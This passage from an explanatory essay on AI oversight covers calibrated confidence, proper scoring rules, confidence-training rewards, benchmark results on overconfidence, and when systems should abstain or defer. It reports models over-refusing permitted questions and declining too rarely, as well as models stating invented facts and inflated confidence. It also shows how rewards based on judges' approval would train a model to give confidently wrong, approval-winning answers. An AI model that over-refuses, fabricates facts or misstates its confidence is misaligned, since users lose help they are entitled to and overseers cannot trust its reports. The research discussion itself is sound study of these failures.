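A developer who knows how often judges err can convert an approval into a probability that the answer is right. Suppose that half of a system's answers are correct, and that judges approve 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they approve 45 correct ones and 30 wrong ones, so the probability that an approved answer is right is 45 in 75, or 60%.

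The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of new evidence. If *c* is the share of answers that are correct before anyone judges them, *a* is the share of correct answers that judges approve, and *f* is their false positive rate, then the chance that an approved answer is right is

(c × a) / (c × a + (1 − c) × f).

The table applies it to four groups of judges, again with half of the answers correct.

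| Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Chance that an approved answer is right | Chance that a rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |

When judges approve 90% of both correct and incorrect answers, their approval carries no information, and the chance that an approved answer is correct stays at 50%. The judges in the bottom row share a misconception, so their approval is a reason to doubt an answer. The chance also depends on the share of answers that were correct to begin with. If that share were only 10%, approval from the judges in the second row would raise the chance to just 14%.

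Applying the rule once for each approval works only if the judges err independently. Each approval from the judges in the second row multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so ten independent approvals would raise an even chance to about 98%. If the judges share a false belief, their errors are not independent, and a system that reports 98% based on their approvals is badly overconfident.

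The developer may also be unsure of the judges' error rates. If false positive rates of 60% and 90% seem equally likely, their average is 75%, and an approved answer has about a 55% chance of being right. Measuring the real rates requires experiments on questions with known answers. These measurements can go out of date, because training can make a system's wrong answers more persuasive.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

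A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. Free-form answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) dealt with this by showing a model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading the probability of "true". The results were an early sign that models contain usable information about which of their answers are right.

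Further training can make these probabilities less reliable. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models that have only learned to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction training and human feedback training worsen their calibration, even when accuracy improves. One likely reason is that human feedback training can amplify judges' preferences, so that a token probability reflects how strongly training favoured the answer.

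Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that for chatbots of the time, stated percentages were usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the error. Commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities can also provide these percentages. But a stated percentage is generated text, and the context can change it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

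A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer, as Jain and colleagues did with their AI judge. This detects mistakes that vary between attempts, but not mistakes that the model repeats every time. Comparing different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, but models trained on the same web pages may share false beliefs.

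The last method uses a *probe*, a small program that predicts whether a model's answer will be right from the internal numbers the model computes while it processes the question. To build one, researchers need a set of the model's answers marked right or wrong. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of summarising these numbers across seven sets of questions. The simplest probes, which take a weighted sum, were hard to beat on familiar questions, and 128 to 256 marked answers were enough for most of the benefit.

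A probe also inherits errors from the graded answers it is trained on. Srey and colleagues got worse probes when they graded answers by word overlap with a reference answer than when an AI judge did the grading. If a developer had answers graded by people who think ibuprofen is harmless, the probe would detect popular opinion, no matter which of the model's layers it read. Token probabilities and repeated sampling don't require graded answers, but they measure how settled the model's answer is, and a settled answer can be wrong.

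### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

If a developer wants to train a system to report its confidence, the reward must be highest when the report is honest. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, meets this requirement. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence, a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system that reports 70% confidence scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if its answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is wrong.

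The table shows the average penalty for a system whose answer has a 70% chance of being right. The last column uses the gap without squaring it.

| Stated confidence | Average squared gap (Brier) | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an AI system has a 70% chance of being right, it gets the lowest average penalty under the Brier score by reporting 70% confidence. When *p* is the real chance of being right and *q* is the stated confidence, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so overstating or understating confidence adds the square of the difference. Statisticians call a rule that gives the best average score for reporting the real chance a *proper scoring rule*.

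A penalty equal to the plain gap between a system's stated confidence and the outcome rewards bluffing, because a system that doesn't know the outcome does best by reporting 100% whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) nevertheless proposes a penalty of this form to protect calibration during human feedback training, noting correctly that it is smallest when confidence exactly matches the outcome. The paper is more convincing when it points out that any such penalty needs ground truth, which developers usually lack for open-ended answers.

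### Training models to report their confidence

Most training on problems with automatic checks gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised a small model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became more confident even in its wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared a range of rewards and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness. These rewards were based on ground truth, so replacing human judges with perfect ones would not by itself produce a calibrated system.

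Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score.

If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability *p* of being right receives an average reward of p². A 70% answer averages 0.49 and a 30% answer averages 0.09, so the model does best by giving the most likely answer and stating its actual probability of being right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

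Damani and colleagues also prove that some proper scoring rules fail in this formula, including the logarithmic score, a common alternative that penalises a system by −ln(q) when it is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. If a system gives an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports 50% confidence, it earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would earn 0, which is more, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the one point for being right, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds one.

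The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then measured the model's *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they sorted answers into groups by confidence, found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every group.

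| Training and source of the confidence figure | Error on HotpotQA | Error on six unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, probe | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, second model trained to rate the answers | 0.07 | 0.24 |
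| Correctness and Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, against 63.0% with the correctness reward). Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Later work has built on the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

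On unfamiliar tests, the model trained with the Brier score was still the best in the table, but its error of 0.21 means its confidence was typically about 21 points off. Its confidence was also inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues added up the model's confidence in several incompatible answers it had given to the same question, the total often exceeded 100%.

All of this depends on knowing which answers are right. If a developer replaced correctness with judges' approval, the same formula would reward the answer most likely to win approval. A wrong answer about ibuprofen that 70% of judges approve would earn 0.49 on average, and a right answer that 30% approve would earn 0.09. The trained system would give the wrong answer and report 70% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated to the judges' approval.

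### Confidence on hard questions

The best-known test of calibration on expert questions is Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes it as 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, each with an unambiguous answer that a quick internet search will not find. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists each model's accuracy and its calibration error, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. When the test came out, models were right less than 10% of the time, with calibration errors above 80 points. In late 2026 the most accurate model on the page scored 54.8% with an error of 39 points. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51 points, so accuracy is a poor guide to how far a model's confidence deserves trust.

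These errors probably overstate the problem because the organisers accepted most questions only if several leading models had failed them. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, and a test made up of only the ones it got wrong would make it look severely overconfident. The effect is largest for the models used for screening and smaller for later models.

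Some of the official answers were also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and retested models. On the revised items, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points. Much of the apparent overconfidence on those items came from mistakes by the experts who wrote and reviewed them. Across the whole test, calibration error fell only from 56 to 49 points.

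Other tests find smaller gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, and these gaps differ between developers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

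ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and compared them with one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, about level with the volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the average for someone who guesses every answer and says 25%. That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the Brier score depends on difficulty as well as honesty. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. But no calibrated system can average more than 0.25, so the 0.367 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clear evidence of bad calibration.

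Overconfidence also tends to grow as questions get harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, whose average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. On easy tests the models were underconfident. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers had the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the real probability from American life tables. On the hardest version, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated over the whole test, with average confidence of 53.5% and a score of 54.2%.

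People show the same pattern. The researchers favour a simple explanation, that confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, so it stays too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If so, a system that is well calibrated on routine questions about medicines will look more trustworthy than it is on the questions where its judges most need a warning.

In most of these tests, somebody knew the answer before the model replied. Predicting the result of an experiment is closer to the situation that worries Irving and Askell. *SciPredict* (2026) found that models' stated confidence in such predictions was poorly calibrated. Human experts rated how predictable each result was, and both people and models were more accurate on the results the experts rated more predictable. The experts could therefore tell better than the models which questions were answerable.

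The most extreme case comes from open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. Eight had already been solved, and five more were badly stated. The model's average confidence on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes. It settled nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

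Some of this overconfidence came from the set-up, because anyone who picks problems because they look solvable will pick many that are harder than they look. The figures also concern what the model could accomplish, and a system can be sure that a conjecture is true without being able to prove it. Still, a gap of more than 50 points is too large for selection alone to explain.

The same figures were useful for ranking. When a problem the model solved was paired with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had the higher figure about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The model solved four of the 17 problems with at least 75% confidence and five of the other 70. These results rest on only nine successes, some of which shared a method. A good ranking is enough for a developer who wants to send the most doubtful answers to a specialist, but the figure itself must be accurate if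 the developer wants to tell the man with the sore back that an answer is 90% likely to be right.

### Whether confidence survives a change of subject

A developer can sometimes correct an AI system's inaccurate confidence figures. For example, if answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the developer can display 60% instead. The correction is reliable only while the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same, and several experiments found that this relation changes with the subject.

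In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the probe's calibration error nearly quadrupled on questions from unfamiliar tests. Srey and colleagues found that probes also got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the questions came from another dataset, especially when the type of task changed too. More elaborate probes generally did worse than simple ones on the new datasets, perhaps because they had picked up quirks of the training questions.

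Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They trained each of ten fairly small models to estimate, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, the probability it would put on the correct option. They then tested the models on topics left out of the training. Before training, the models' estimates had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73.

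Much of that apparent success came from a substitute for accuracy. On medical questions, one model's estimates correlated more strongly with its *consistency* (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Consistency here means how strongly the model favoured one option, whether right or wrong. Accuracy and consistency usually go together, because a competent model that always gives the same answer is mostly right, but they diverge when the model reliably picks the same wrong option. On many questions of that kind, its accuracy was close to zero and its estimate was high. The estimate never fell below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although the model often did worse than that.

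The same model's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and that this carried over to new subjects. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions close to those they had trained on.

The models answered without reasoning first, and a larger model with time to think might detect more of its own errors. But the result is concerning for hard-to-supervise questions in particular. A model that has absorbed the popular belief about ibuprofen from thousands of web pages will repeat it every time, and if its confidence rises with the consistency of its answers, it will report high confidence in that belief. Training can fix this on questions close to those with known answers, because there it corrects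 the model whenever it is confidently wrong.

### How people read a system's confidence

A well-calibrated confidence figure helps a judge only if she sees it. Most chatbots answer in ordinary prose, so users have to guess from it how sure the system is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this. In the main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they took from token probabilities and did not show to the participants.

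People generally thought the models' answers were more accurate than they were. Some of this overestimation was reasonable, because the researchers had chosen many questions on which the models were unsure, and participants had no way to know that. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is a better test. When one answer was right and another was wrong, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' normal explanations were more confident in the right one about 59–60% of the time, which is not far above chance.

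The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People sensibly trusted answers less when the explanation expressed doubt. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Training on human feedback could therefore favour long, confident answers over ones that admit uncertainty.

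Steyvers and colleagues found that when the phrases a model used to express confidence matched its internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They found this by selecting existing responses in which the two happened to match, so they did not test a system that chooses its wording as it answers. The method also reproduces any errors in the model's internal confidence, so a model that is consistently mistaken about ibuprofen would still write "I am sure".

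In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants see which of its answers to doubt, but it did not improve their own answers because they did not know enough to correct the model's.

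## When an AI system should decline to answer

A confidence estimate is useful only if it changes what the system does. A system that gives its answer about ibuprofen a 60% chance of being right can answer anyway, say that it does not know, ask the man which tablets he takes, or send him to a pharmacist. The last three are forms of *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act, or passing the question to someone else.

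### How sure the system needs to be

The right level of confidence depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and silence scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × c.

This beats silence only if *p* is greater than c / (1 + c).

| Loss from a wrong answer (*c*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer with an 80% chance |
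|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 99 | 99% | −19.0 |

An 80% chance of being right is high enough for an AI system to answer a question about a pharmacy's opening hours, where a mistake means a wasted walk, but too low for a question about a drug that could damage someone's kidneys. Somebody therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be, and people with different values may set a different minimum chance for answering.

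The idea of letting a system decline to answer is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version that assigns a loss to errors and minimizes the expected loss. The rule depends on the system's probability estimates, so if they are wrong, the system will reject the wrong inputs.

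If there is also a penalty of *s* points for silence, the threshold for answering falls to (c − s) / (1 + c). With *c* at 9, a 4-point penalty for silence lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. If silence loses as many points as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always give its best guess.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models set *c* to zero. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random averages a quarter of a point.

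Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps to explain why *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact, persist despite much work to prevent them. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still rank below a fair answer containing an invented fact. The researchers also asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

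*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Four leading models were then given a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers and gave no final answer if the two disagreed.

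| Model | Accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score if an error loses 1 point, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply that the safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions. Most users would welcome that trade-off, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

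Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer otherwise. With the penalty stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. But without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, and would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the threshold does not help much if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

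Nobody has measured how far the scoring of public tests shapes the way developers train their models. The link is clearest where a test is also used as a training reward, because a model then earns nothing for declining, however little it knows (*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, 2026). Human judges may also discourage models from declining. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. An honest "I don't know" could then score below a well-written mistake, whereas nine of the ten tests score the two equally.

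### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a careful person would decline to answer outright, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated. Some models did almost perfectly on questions whose answers nobody knows, but they hardly ever declined when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were barely better than smaller ones.

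Training models to reason at length made them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had started from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. More time to reason made a model more accurate on questions that had answers, but no better at declining the others, and sometimes worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, and some invented the missing fact.

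The researchers suspect that reasoning training reduces abstention because its reward comes mostly from automatic checks that only a definite answer can pass. Results from Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a version from each stage of training, fit this explanation. Imitating example answers and learning from preferences both tended to increase abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, then reduced it. Replacing fallible judges with a perfect answer key can therefore make a system more accurate but less likely to abstain when it cannot answer.

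Later work suggests that developers can change much of this behaviour. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to report it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models, which wrote at great length on the questions they should have declined. Rewarding shorter reasoning helped. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues improved abstention just by adding instructions that described when to abstain, although they doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

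When a question has no answer, a careful reader can often tell from its wording. That is harder when the question has an answer that the model may not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions of this second kind, covering 42 professional topics. Models gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and were told to answer only if they were confident. The best of 36 models scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three scored above zero, so a system that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth.

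Scores have since risen a great deal. The *AA-Omniscience* page of Artificial Analysis, the company that created the test, listed a best score of 44 on the original questions in 2026. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 67 on the new set. The share of wrong answers in the table follows from each model's score and accuracy.

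| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (original questions) | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (original questions) | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (new questions) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Most of the improvement on the original questions came from knowing more. When Claude Fable 5.1 did not have the right answer, it was less likely than its predecessor to decline to answer, though the questions it still missed were presumably harder. Deducting one point per error is also appropriate only when mistakes are fairly harmless. If Claude Fable 5.2 behaved the same way when each error lost it 9 points, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, well below the score for answering nothing.

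TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that when Gemini 3 Flash did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 91% of the time rather than declining. For two versions of Gemini 4, tested on the newer questions, the figure is 4%. A model can get a low figure by declining almost everything, as a very small model that reached 1% on the original questions presumably did. Still, these versions of Gemini 4 gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions, and a hospital might reasonably prefer one of them to a model with a higher score.

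A model can also signal doubt without refusing, by hedging or stating its assumptions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models seldom did so unprompted. About 75% of their wrong answers contained no hedge, and when a question lacked a necessary detail, they stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 answers. The question from the man with the sore back lacks such a detail, because he has not said which tablets he takes.

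### Questions on which everyone is sure

All of these methods rely on a system being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. A system whose confidence is calibrated only to its judges will be less confident where they disagree, but will remain confident where they share a mistake.

| Kind of question | Number | System's confidence | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 95% | 57 |
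| Judges are divided | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| Judges share a misconception | 10 | 95% | 1 |

If the system answers everything, it makes 21 mistakes. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it declines the 30 questions on which judges are divided and avoids nine of those mistakes. It still makes 12 mistakes in the remaining 70 answers, nine of them from the misconception. Its accuracy on those 70 is about 83%, although its confidence implies 95%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, it scores 58 − 9 × 12 = −50, even though it followed the threshold rule exactly. With a threshold above 95%, it would decline every question, because it is as confident about the misconceptions as about the routine questions.

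Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of asking a model the same question twice catches a guessed birthday, because the model will probably guess a different date the second time, but it misses a popular misconception about ibuprofen, which the model will probably repeat. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is true of the birthday, but not of the misconception, because the model isn't uncertain about it. Kalai and colleagues note that later training has reduced some common misconceptions that models pick up from the web. This works when the trainers' beliefs are more accurate than what is on the web, and on a hard-to-supervise question they may not be.

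*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with AI judges. JEV, a cheap AI judge, gives a probability with each verdict. The researchers accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6, a far more expensive model. On 1,610 pairs of answers, 31% of the decisions went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

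Declining when unsure can work very well, but JEV's confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. The score for how well its confidence identified its errors fell from 0.84 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the task was to judge prose with no reference text, every language model tested was close to chance and still confident.

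### The case for giving up

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell are hopeful about abstention. They call giving up on some questions "our most powerful intervention", because people do not need AI systems to answer everything. When a decision might be catastrophic, people can delay it and gather more data. Inaction may not be the best choice, they argue, but it is hopefully safe, and it matches the situation in which nobody has a powerful AI system at all. This argument needs four things to be true:

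1. The system, or somebody overseeing it, can tell which questions to leave alone.
2. A safe fallback exists, such as waiting or asking people to deliberate further.
3. The fallback leaves people no worse off than they would be without the system.
4. The people who operate the system accept its silence.

The last of these is unstated, but the other three make no difference without it. Shared misconceptions are the main threat to the first. The others depend heavily on the situation.

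Irving and Askell themselves describe the hardest case for abstaining. A driver whose brakes have failed must dodge an obstacle to the left or to the right. She knows she is unsure, but she has no safe fallback, because driving straight on is also a choice and probably the worst one. If a self-driving car responded by handing the wheel to a passenger with a second to spare, the passenger would be worse off than if he had been driving all along. The only good time to abstain is earlier. A car that tests its brakes before it moves can refuse to set off, and its owner will probably accept that as long as false alarms are rare.

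It is less clear that a system should decline to answer an urgent medical question. Suppose the man took the ibuprofen and writes at two in the morning that he feels faint and has barely urinated all day. The results on MediQ give reason to doubt that a system would notice which facts it was missing. If it did notice but only declined to answer, he might go back to bed, when without the system he might have phoned a helpline. Declining could therefore leave him worse off than having no system.

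A better reply would tell him to get medical help at once, which is sound advice whether or not the tablets are to blame. Irving and Askell allow for such a reply, since they also recommend actions that are reasonable however the uncertainty is resolved. Giving this advice is still an action, though, and the system needs some medical knowledge to choose it. The operator's willingness to accept silence does not protect users. A company worried about lawsuits may be content with a system that refuses to discuss symptoms, even if its users would be safer with an answer.

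An *agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps, can reach a point where stopping is no longer safe. Suppose one is moving a clinic's patient records to a new database and deleting the old copies as it goes. Halfway through, it finds two patients with the same name and cannot tell which allergy belongs to which. Declining at the start would have left the clinic no worse off, but stopping now would leave half the records in each database, and doctors could rely on neither. The clinic could have kept stopping safe by requiring the agent to ask about doubtful cases first and to delete nothing until the end.

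Agents seem to be bad at stopping even before they begin, when stopping is easiest. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot, and measured how often they declined instructions they should not have carried out. They declined 41.3% of the time when the requested object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could have meant more than one object. More reasoning again made GPT-5.4 less likely to decline.

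### The price of silence

Declining to answer is less effective when a rival developer's system will answer. If a cautious system declines to tell a user whether ibuprofen is safe, he can ask another chatbot within seconds. The first developer loses a user, and he may get the wrong answer anyway. Irving and Askell compare inaction with a world that has no powerful AI, but one developer's restraint does not produce that world. The argument for declining is stronger for decisions that a developer or government controls, such as whether to let an AI system run a power station, because nobody can get round a refusal by asking elsewhere.

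Declining to answer can also lower an AI system's place in public rankings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, which refuses some questions under Anthropic's protective policies. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93% and came second when another Claude model answered the questions it refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 56% and came 94th. These refusals came from worries about misuse, not from doubt about the answers, but the same scoring would also lower the rank of a system that declined because it was unsure.

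Some of that punishment is fair, because a system that declines questions it could safely answer, a fault called *over-refusal*, deprives its users of help. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time on a set of harmless questions, where a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point and silence scores 0. If its developer has set the confidence threshold for answering at 90% on all questions, the system stays silent and gives up an average of 0.6 points per question. Over-refusal can also take the form of a vague reply. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained two small models with strict rewards against unsupported claims, and their long answers became safer but less informative. Rewarding coverage alone restored the content but also the unsupported claims. The best compromise rewarded both coverage and well-supported claims, without treating a single unsupported claim as total failure.

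Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, they were usually right to do so. Over-refusal was therefore a smaller problem in their tests than answering when the model should have abstained, but it could grow if developers responded to the results by rewarding abstention too much.

### Passing the question to a person

A system can avoid silence by deferring to someone else. Suppose a person has a chance *h* of being right, and asking her costs *k* points in time and money. Comparing the two average scores shows that the system should answer for itself only if *p* is greater than

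h − k / (1 + c).

When asking a person takes little effort, whether an AI system should defer depends on which of them is more likely to be right. A system that is 70% sure of its answer to a question about ibuprofen should defer to a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, but it gains nothing by deferring to a layperson who is right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and declining scores 0, the system would average −2 points and the layperson −3, so neither should answer.

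The person's accuracy should be measured on the questions that the system passes to her, which will usually be harder than average. Evidence on whether deferring to people helps with such questions is mixed. In Jain and colleagues' study, people's majority vote beat the AI judge on the sentences about which the judge was least certain, so deferring helped. But in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who overruled a language model were right less often than the model. Recchia and colleagues found that taking time for research does not always help.

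Deferring to a person helps least when the judges who trained the system share a mistake. The system is then confident in the wrong answer, so it does not defer, and if it did, the person might make the same mistake. AI judges have this problem too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models. These models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so a second opinion from one of them would have corrected very little.

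A developer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which kinds of question the system must not answer alone, however confident it is. Irving and Askell propose something similar, which is to use what social scientists learn about human uncertainty to test and improve a system's own estimates. A developer who knew that laypeople often misjudge drug interactions could send every question about them to a pharmacist, including those on which the system is 95% sure. This would catch the ten misconceptions in the example above, along with some routine questions that the system would have answered correctly. The developer first has to find out which kinds of question people get wrong.

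## How experiments can measure where human judgement fails

To find out which kinds of question people get wrong, a developer has to test them on questions with known answers. This was hard to do in 2019 for the questions that mattered most, because the AI systems whose answers would be difficult to judge did not exist yet. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes that people play the part of those systems.

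### People in place of AI systems

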